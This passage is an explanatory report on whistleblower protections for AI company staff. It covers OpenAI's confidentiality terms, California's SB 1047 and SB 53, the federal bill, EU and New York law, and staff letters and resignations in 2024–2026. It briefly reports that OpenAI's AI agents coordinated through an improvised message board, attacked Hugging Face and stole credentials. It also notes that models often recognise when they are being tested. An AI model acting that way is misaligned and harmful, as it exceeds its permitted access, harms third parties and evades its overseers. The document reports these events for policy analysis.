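OpenAI's confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The company justifies this by distinguishing between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and by arguing that revealing trade secrets could harm US national security.

The Right to Warn letter also allowed for protecting trade secrets, so the letter and OpenAI's policy are closer on this point than they may seem. But OpenAI's list of misconduct covers unauthorised disclosures of any confidential information, not only trade secrets. A foreign government might gain a lot from learning how OpenAI trained a model, but very little from learning that the company tested it for one week instead of four.

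According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others also lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets. That argument is weaker as a reason to keep a whistleblowing policy private because, as AIWI points out, these policies describe procedures and contain nothing a competitor could use. One company, which The Information did not name, still responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

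By autumn 2026 the companies were starting to give selected outsiders access, which made the boundary between insiders and outsiders harder to draw. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reported that Anthropic had said it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. After its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, another research group, six days of access. At the end of September OpenAI also signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

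Two days after signing it, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the hack. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The three replied that they did not believe they had exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI repeatedly denied punishing them for speaking up about safety.

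The January 2026 policy would have given them little help on this point. A private evaluator is not an "outside authority", so an employee who talks to one relies on OpenAI's permission, and the company can decide afterwards what that permission covered. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal led to a similar dispute in 2024 over a document he had shared with outside researchers.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quoted, knew of no law that protected disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, and his two co-authors argued that under voluntary self-policing a company shares only what it wants. Which side has the better case depends on what the researchers passed on, which OpenAI has not made public. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company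 could have good reasons to protect.

OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by writing down in advance what its staff may tell an evaluator.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There is little good evidence on this. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and reported in *AI Companies* that a large share did not know of or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically learned which employees had taken whistleblowing training.

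AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed or what percentage held each view, so these findings can't show how common distrust is. People who contact a whistleblower organisation may be unusually suspicious of their employers, but the most frightened employees may not talk to it at all.

AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI recruits respondents through selected routes to check that they work at these companies. The survey does not compare or rank the companies, so respondents gain nothing by making their employer look better or worse. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

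The companies could provide better evidence themselves. AIWI is campaigning for them to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how many of the people who report later leave. It found that no major AI company did so, though Anthropic had informally given some figures on the use of its system in a review with METR. The number of reports would be hard to interpret alone, because a company that receives three in a year may have few problems or a hotline that nobody trusts. If all three were anonymous and staff surveys showed that most employees had never heard of the hotline, the second explanation would be much more likely.

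## Laws protecting AI whistleblowers, 2024 to 2026

A whistleblower generally can't sue an AI company just for breaking a promise not to punish her, so she needs a law that protects her. The Right to Warn letter criticized most such laws for covering only reports of illegal acts. California's legislature responded with a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and a narrower one that he signed in 2025. A federal bill has been before Congress since May 2025. The European Union's general whistleblower law, from 2019, has applied to breaches of its AI Act since 2 August 2026.

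### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

The whistleblower section of SB 1047, a California AI bill vetoed in 2024, came close to what the Right to Warn letter had asked for. It would have let employees tell the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer was obeying every law. It would have barred developers from punishing employees for these reports or using employment terms to prevent them. The section also covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

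Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them. Critics had attacked its "heavy-handed mandates", according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These objections mainly concerned the duties on developers, but the veto also ended the whistleblower section.

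### SB 53 and California's safety staff

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) linked the law's protections to concerns that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its new protections only to an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a product engineer who discovers the same danger by chance. The definition doesn't mention contractors, unpaid advisers or former employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments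 had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

Safety staff can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gave fatal medical advice to 200 people in separate conversations would not count.

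A researcher can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague on the safety staff who has power to investigate. The developer may not retaliate, or even "enter into" a contract that prevents such a report, so an employee can object to the contract before the company tries to enforce it. But the rule protects only reports to those recipients. A contract like OpenAI's old one could still forbid her to criticise the company in a newspaper, as long as it allowed these reports.

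If the company retaliates against a whistleblower, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the company's decision, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. She can also ask for a court order while the case continues, and the judge must consider how the retaliation might frighten her colleagues. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

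Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with directors at least once a quarter, excluding any director accused in a report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with recognising that staff need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

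SB 53 may help employees outside the safety teams more through another rule, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk or pay up to $1 million per violation. Breaking a safety promise can therefore be illegal in a way it wasn't when the letter came out. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of law. Any employee of a large developer can now use that law to report that the company has broken its framework.

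If the framework requires a four-week safety test and the company stops after one week, a product engineer who tells the Attorney General is reporting a violation, so section 1102.5 protects her. If the company first changes the framework to require only one week, and publishes the change with its reasons within 30 days, she has no violation to report. Only a colleague on the safety staff could still be protected, and only if the shorter test created a catastrophic danger.

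### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Brian Schatz, had led the five senators' letter to Sam Altman in July 2024. Members of the House introduced a companion bill the same day.

*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, cited his 2024 letter to Altman about OpenAI's non-disclosure, severance and non-disparagement agreements. LawAI described the bill as the culmination of the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork.

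It covers far more people than SB 53: current and former employees, and current and former independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

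Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with power to act. They would be protected even if they were mistaken, as long as their belief was reasonable.

The third item would have covered the subject of the memo about OpenAI's security that Leopold Aschenbrenner sent to a couple of board members. The bill would have protected him for sending it if a court accepted that directors work for the company. He would then have had to show that the memo contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denies. If he did, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. OpenAI's stated complaint was that he shared a different document with outside researchers, and the bill would not have protected him for that.

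A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. A researcher who lost two years of a $400,000 salary would receive $1.6 million in double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first, as OpenAI's General Release would have done.

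The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but whistleblowers may have to act much sooner. It borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation law that gives people only 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor.

The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that the bill offers no financial awards for reporting. An AI researcher who gave Congress a valuable warning would therefore receive no money, whereas someone who reports securities fraud to the SEC may receive a share of the penalties.

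### Weaknesses in the federal bill

The most contested phrase is "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. An employer could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself, as federal law already does for government employees.

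The bill's reasonable-belief test reduces this problem, because a whistleblower would not have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. But she would still need a reason to believe it was. If she reported a danger to a regulator the day after discovering it, before telling anyone at work, the company could argue that it had not had a chance to respond.

The treatment of equity is also uncertain. Sayidali and colleagues observe that courts might consider the value of a private company's equity too speculative to compensate. They propose adding a sentence that makes an equity clawback an express form of retaliation. The existing text does give former employees an argument, because it forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. A company that excluded a former employee from a tender offer because she had written to a senator would seem to violate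 that provision. It is less clear what a court would award her, because double back pay is based on lost pay, and she might have lost none.

The bill would also do little for someone who has not yet decided whether to speak. It would stop an employer from using a contract to defeat a whistleblower's rights, but would not punish the employer for writing the contract. According to a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, broad NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. Sayidali and colleagues, who cite the report, favour a rule like the SEC's, under which imposing the contract is itself a violation. SB 53 already has a similar rule for safety staff.

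Outside testers are the other large group without protection. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. A researcher at an independent evaluation organisation may see that an AI company has reported only its favourable results. Because the company doesn't pay her, she has no claim if it cuts off her access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access under a written agreement.

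Supporters have focused on what insiders know. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in Grassley's announcement that employees have "firsthand knowledge" of practices that may endanger the public. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 groups endorsed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it.

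That committee has not acted on the bill. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the May 2025 referral as the latest action. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill in October, and neither version is known to have become law by early December 2026.

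A different proposal could weaken existing state protections. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had co-signed Elizabeth Warren's August 2024 letter to OpenAI, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) also includes a section against retaliation, so the net effect on staff would depend on how much of SB 53 the act displaced. In a letter about earlier proposals, the National Whistleblower Center (2025) and its allies warned that eliminating state AI laws would "strip away critical protections for whistleblowers".

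### The European Union's whistleblower directive

Unlike the American bills, the EU's AI Act relies on a general whistleblower directive, which Article 87 applies to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, if they learned of the breach through their work. Each member state implements the directive through its own law.

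In principle, the EU whistleblower directive covers only breaches, a limit that the Right to Warn letter's signatories complained about. But it defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and the AI Act's rules are broad. They require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public health and safety. An employee who reasonably believes her company is releasing a model without dealing with such a risk can therefore often describe the danger as a breach, whereas in the United States the same release might not break any law.

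Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a worker can report directly to the authorities without telling her employer. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. For the tool's first eight months, the directive protected people who used it to report a breach of the AI Act only if the breach also fell under another area the directive covered, such as product safety or data protection.

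The directive is also the only one of these laws that expressly protects some disclosures to the press. It does so under the conditions listed in OpenAI's policy for its EU staff, such as inaction by the authorities or an imminent danger. If one of these conditions applies, and a whistleblower reasonably believes that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal the breach, she is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. This protection can cover even trade secrets. Once she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, her employer must prove that the report was not the reason for the harm. She can't waive these rights by signing an agreement.

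### New York's RAISE Act and its older labour law

New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models, originally included protections for employees. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described a version that required employers to post notices of employees' rights and let people ask a court for an injunction. Lawmakers later removed the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

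The removal mattered less than it would have in most states. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors in any industry who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the conduct behind it is legal. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must normally try to tell the employer before going to a public body. If the employer retaliates, a court can order reinstatement, back pay, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, with punitive damages in the worst cases.

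In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The word "unsafe" has a legal significance in New York that it would lack in most other states.

### A warning about a lawful launch

Suppose a researcher tests whether her company's models could help someone make a biological weapon. The company runs every test its published framework requires, and the new model passes. She thinks the tests missed something and that the model could help cause an outbreak, but her managers disagree and schedule the launch. She knows of no law that forbids the launch. On 1 March she sends her analysis to a regulator. Nothing happens, and on 1 May she gives the analysis to a newspaper.

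The answers below assume that she works where each law applies and reasonably believes what she reports.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Report to the regulator | Disclosure to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed | Would have been protected | Not covered |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Protected, because she works on safety and fears a catastrophe | Not covered |
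| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not enacted | Would be protected if she reasonably thinks the managers' response was inadequate | Not covered |
| EU directive with the AI Act | In force | Protected if she reasonably believes the company failed to deal with a systemic risk | Possibly protected, but 1 May may be too early |
| New York, section 740 | In force | Protected, because she told her managers first | Not covered |

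California's SB 53 would not protect her report if she had designed the product instead of testing it. It also might not protect her report if she had resigned in February, although the federal bill and the EU and New York laws all cover former employees. If she expected the model to injure 30 people instead of 60, and to cause little property damage, the risk would fall below California's threshold, but the other laws in force might still cover it.

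In Europe, authorities normally have three months to respond to a report, or six in justified cases. In this example, they would have until about 1 June. She could speak on 1 May only if another exception applied, such as an imminent danger to the public. A launch the following week might qualify.

In the United States, the interview could also weaken the protection for her earlier report. If the company fired her on 2 May, she could argue that her letter to the regulator contributed to the decision. The company would answer that it would have fired anyone who gave confidential test results to a newspaper. SB 53 allows this kind of independent reason as a defense, and the company could probably offer strong evidence for it.

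Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) criticises American law for punishing workers who warn the wrong audience, and argues that protection should depend on the warning rather than the channel. Gitau and colleagues suggest a more limited change, amending the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

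Under the federal bill, a whistleblower could reach the public indirectly by giving information to any member of Congress, who could then decide to publicise it. Something similar happened in July 2024, when Grassley's office gave reporters the whistleblowers' letter about OpenAI's contracts. But the whistleblower would depend on a politician to judge which details were safe to publish.

### Trade secrets and speculative dangers

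Companies have mainly argued that such bills could expose trade secrets. This argument is weak against SB 53 and the federal bill because both protect only reports made to the government or within the company. California also exempts these reports from its public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and national security before passing a report to another agency. The argument is stronger against protecting disclosures to the press.

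A harder problem is how courts would judge warnings about harms that have not happened. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, without requiring a catastrophe before someone may speak. But those cases involved government employees, and courts have asked how likely the harm was and how soon it might occur. A warning that a particular model gave working instructions for growing a dangerous virus would probably meet the standard. Daniel Kokotajlo's belief that AGI might arrive by 2027 and end in disaster probably would not, because it identified no specific danger in any one system.

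Even a protected report may achieve little. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek penalties for certain violations, but it does not let the state stop a launch that breaks no rule. In the researcher's case, officials could read her analysis and pass it to the governor or a federal agency, but they would have no legal means to delay the model's release.

### Known use of the new protections

There are no publicly known lawsuits or court rulings under SB 53's whistleblower provisions, and no publicly known cases of someone relying on the EU directive to report a breach of the AI Act.

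Two disputes at OpenAI in 2026 suggest why cases may be rare. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would help her only if she had reported a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and a risk to children using a chatbot would rarely meet that threshold. The dispute with the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn concerned contacts with private safety organisations, and the law does not protect disclosures to such organisations.

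Better evidence should come from California's Attorney General, who must publish anonymised information about reports from safety staff every year, beginning in January 2027.

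## What current and former staff have said since the release

Since May 2024, former OpenAI employees have criticised the company before the Senate, in a court filing and in a national magazine, mostly under their own names. More have spoken publicly since the release than before it. It is harder to show that they spoke because OpenAI stopped threatening their equity, because much else changed in the same two and a half years.

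### The first statements, 2024

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, announced on X on 22 May 2024 that she had resigned. She had given notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were leaving. She wrote that she shared their concerns and had others. She wanted OpenAI to improve its decision-making, accountability, documentation and enforcement of its own policies, and to do more about the effects of its technology on inequality, rights and the environment. She gave no examples. Krueger resigned before the first Vox report and spoke on the day OpenAI announced its reversal, so her statement is weak evidence that the release encouraged people to speak.

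When William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, his explanation was "no comment". He signed the Right to Warn letter in June. In August, he and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that OpenAI's complaints about SB 1047, the California AI bill, "do not seem in good faith", as Goldman reported.

On 17 September Saunders testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside the former OpenAI director Helen Toner and former employees of Google and Meta. He said that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other employees, bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already called the company's security badly inadequate, but Saunders gave the public more specific information.

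His move from "no comment" to sworn criticism is what one would expect if the exit terms had been keeping people quiet. It isn't proof, because people often find it easier to criticise an employer some months after leaving, and by September he was speaking as part of a group of former colleagues.

In October, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the policy researcher Miles Brundage was leaving and that Suchir Balaji, a former researcher, had accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law when it trained its models. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, then left too. In a public post described in TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*, she cited changes in the company's culture and in her ability to work on safety.

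### The court brief and the letter to the attorneys general

In April 2025, twelve former employees signed the brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit that contained Todor Markov's declaration about Sam Altman. Four of them, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright, had signed the Right to Warn letter by name. The brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. According to Goldman, Markov wrote that the company's charter had been "a smoke screen" for attracting and keeping idealistic staff.

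Less than two weeks later, nine former employees and more than 20 other people published an open letter called Not For Private Gain. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt OpenAI's planned restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. According to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025), they argued that losing this control would threaten OpenAI's charitable purpose and leave the attorneys general unable to protect the public, which the nonprofit exists to benefit.

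OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would be strengthened and that its new structure would resemble Anthropic's, "where some of these former employees now work". Markov, who had joined the brief, did work at Anthropic, but the group behind the letter pointed out that none of its own former OpenAI signatories did.

Five people signed both documents, so 16 different former employees took part. One was Ryan Lowe, who, when he left in spring 2024, had said only that he had other projects under way. That is far more people than the handful who had criticised OpenAI before the release. But more than 500 people may have signed its exit agreements by May 2024, and even if all 16 were among them, they made up only about 3 percent of that group.

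The former employees may still have influenced the restructuring. The attorneys general secured 20 concessions before allowing it, according to a later report by the same group, Not For Private Gain (2026), and the nonprofit kept control of the new corporation. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had also pressed for changes, so nobody can say how much the former employees contributed. Their argument rested largely on OpenAI's legal duties, so they could make it without revealing confidential information.

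### Current staff in 2024 and 2026

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter withheld their names. On 28 July 2026, staff at several AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research. A copy of the signatory list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named.

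| Signatories from OpenAI's current staff | Right to Warn, June 2024 | Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4 | 330 |
| By name | 0 | 272 |
| Anonymous | 4 | 58 |
| Share who gave their names | 0% | 82% |

In 2026, OpenAI's staff were also more willing to give their names than staff elsewhere. Of the signatories from OpenAI, 18 percent signed anonymously, compared with 26 percent of the others. More people signed later, and the final number from OpenAI was 394, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

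Part of the increase reflects the company's growth. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 350 of OpenAI's 10,473 employees, or 3.3 percent, had signed by the evening of 28 July. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023 and more by June 2024, so the four who signed that month were at most about 0.5 percent of its staff. If the same share had signed in 2026, at most about 54 employees would have done so.

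Signing the second letter took much less courage. It criticised no company and did not call for anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it publicly, so employees who added their names were agreeing with their bosses. It is more surprising that 58 of their colleagues still withheld their names, although they may have been worried about strangers online or future employers rather than OpenAI.

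Some signatories went further in comments published alongside their names. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI gets better and better at improving AI. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Both criticised the race among companies and countries more than their employer.

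Current staff took a bigger risk when they objected to OpenAI's actions. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company for sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring, and wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career. OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas as a way to find out who was funding the critics. Achiam had opposed the Right to Warn letter because it would let staff disclose confidential information, which his own criticism did not require.

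TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the employees signed the letter in early 2026 to urge limits on military AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time for work under terms Anthropic had rejected. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March on "principle" over OpenAI's handling of its partnership with the Defense Department.

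### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

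Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, when he spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there vested. Anyone who leaves that early gives up their equity, whereas Kokotajlo had risked equity that had already vested. But Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, which he was also criticising, and under OpenAI's old exit terms he could have lost it for saying the same thing.

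Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected competitive pressure to lead companies to cut corners. He was also troubled that models now often recognise when someone is testing them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk.

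David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI relied on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as its systems became more capable.

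He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or reactor safety. He and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. He concluded that the incentives for safety would have to come largely from outside the company.

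OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its security and monitoring, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A pause can limit the damage from a problem that staff have noticed, but Robinson had complained that the company moved too fast to prevent problems.

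### Opinions, criticism and new facts

The table sorts the main statements by what they added to public knowledge.

| Statement | Opinion about risk | Criticism of conduct | New facts about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger, May 2024 | Little | Weak accountability and enforcement of policies | None |
| Saunders to the Senate, September 2024 | AGI could arrive within a few years | Poor security | Hundreds of employees could have stolen GPT-4 |
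| Brief by 12 former employees, April 2025 | Little | OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission | None about its AI systems |
| Not For Private Gain letter, April 2025 | Little | The restructuring would remove safeguards | None |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | AI progress may outrun human control | None | None |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Companies are racing recklessly | None |
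| Robinson, October 2026 | Failures will grow with the models' abilities | Too much haste and too little planning | Lack of staff experienced in other dangerous industries |

Most of these people offered opinions or criticism, and only Saunders described a serious technical weakness that outsiders had not known about. This may be because the release lifted the ban on disparagement but kept the confidentiality agreements, or because insiders had little else to reveal.

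The Hugging Face incident counts against that second explanation. Not For Private Gain recounts that in May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed AI agents working on separate tasks communicating through an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. In July, around 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and stole internal credentials. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. So for about two months, some insiders knew of a warning sign that was not public.

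An engineer who had seen those messages in May and been alarmed could have written publicly that OpenAI was moving too fast to control its models. But mentioning the message board would probably have breached her confidentiality agreement, and without it her post would have looked like many others. If she worked on safety, SB 53 might have protected a report to California's Attorney General, but not an interview with a newspaper.

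The public instead learned the details from Hugging Face, OpenAI's report and later remarks by OpenAI researchers, one of whom said "related incidents have been happening for a while". Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. None of these disclosures depended on a former employee being free to disparage the company.

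### Other reasons people spoke more

The number of signatories did not increase much more at OpenAI than at companies that had never threatened vested equity, so the release was probably not the main reason for the increase. One current Google DeepMind employee signed the Right to Warn letter, and 199 people from Google signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day. At Anthropic, which says it never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, the number of signatories went from zero to 546, almost 10 percent of the staff and about three times OpenAI's share. The comparison is rough because former OpenAI staff organised the first letter, but it suggests that something affecting the whole industry led most of the signatories to sign.

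Current staff also hadn't yet received exit papers. The old terms could have indirectly discouraged them from criticising OpenAI, because someone who did so might want to keep her equity when she left. But OpenAI had more direct ways to punish a current employee, such as dismissing her.

The Hugging Face attack probably did more. On 21 July, a week before the letter came out, OpenAI revealed its part in the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter. Employees who might have worried about seeming disloyal could now quote their own chief executives.

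Public attention had also grown, so a resignation could reach far more people than Kokotajlo's few forum comments had in 2024. There were also more people to resign. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the head of safety systems, the head of ethics, a former leader of safety teams and Achiam among OpenAI's recent departures.

New laws explain much less, because SB 53 would not have protected Coxon's post or Robinson's essay, and no American law required OpenAI or Anthropic to tolerate the letters.

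The release matters more for former employees who still hold equity. Markov had much of his savings in OpenAI equity when he accused its chief executive of lying to staff. Under the old terms, a former employee who did that could have lost all his equity. Some people would have spoken anyway, as Kokotajlo did, but the release probably made this kind of criticism more common. It can't explain why hundreds of current staff signed in 2026.

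### What still holds people back

Confidentiality remains the main legal obstacle, and it affects research as well as accusations. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that there had been a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI's statement in response did not address how it reviewed research.

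Equity can discourage criticism even when nobody threatens to take it away. Coxon alluded to this when he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A former employee with $5 million of OpenAI stock would lose $1 million if a scandal reduced the company's value by a fifth. One critical essay is unlikely to do that, but evidence of a serious hidden danger might, so the incentive to stay quiet is strongest for the people with the most important things to reveal.

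The most prominent allegation of retaliation since the release concerns the three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. On 8 October they published an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee or advise on safety. They wrote that the dismissals had left their former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that if people could now be fired for behaviour that was normal the month before, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was still allowed.

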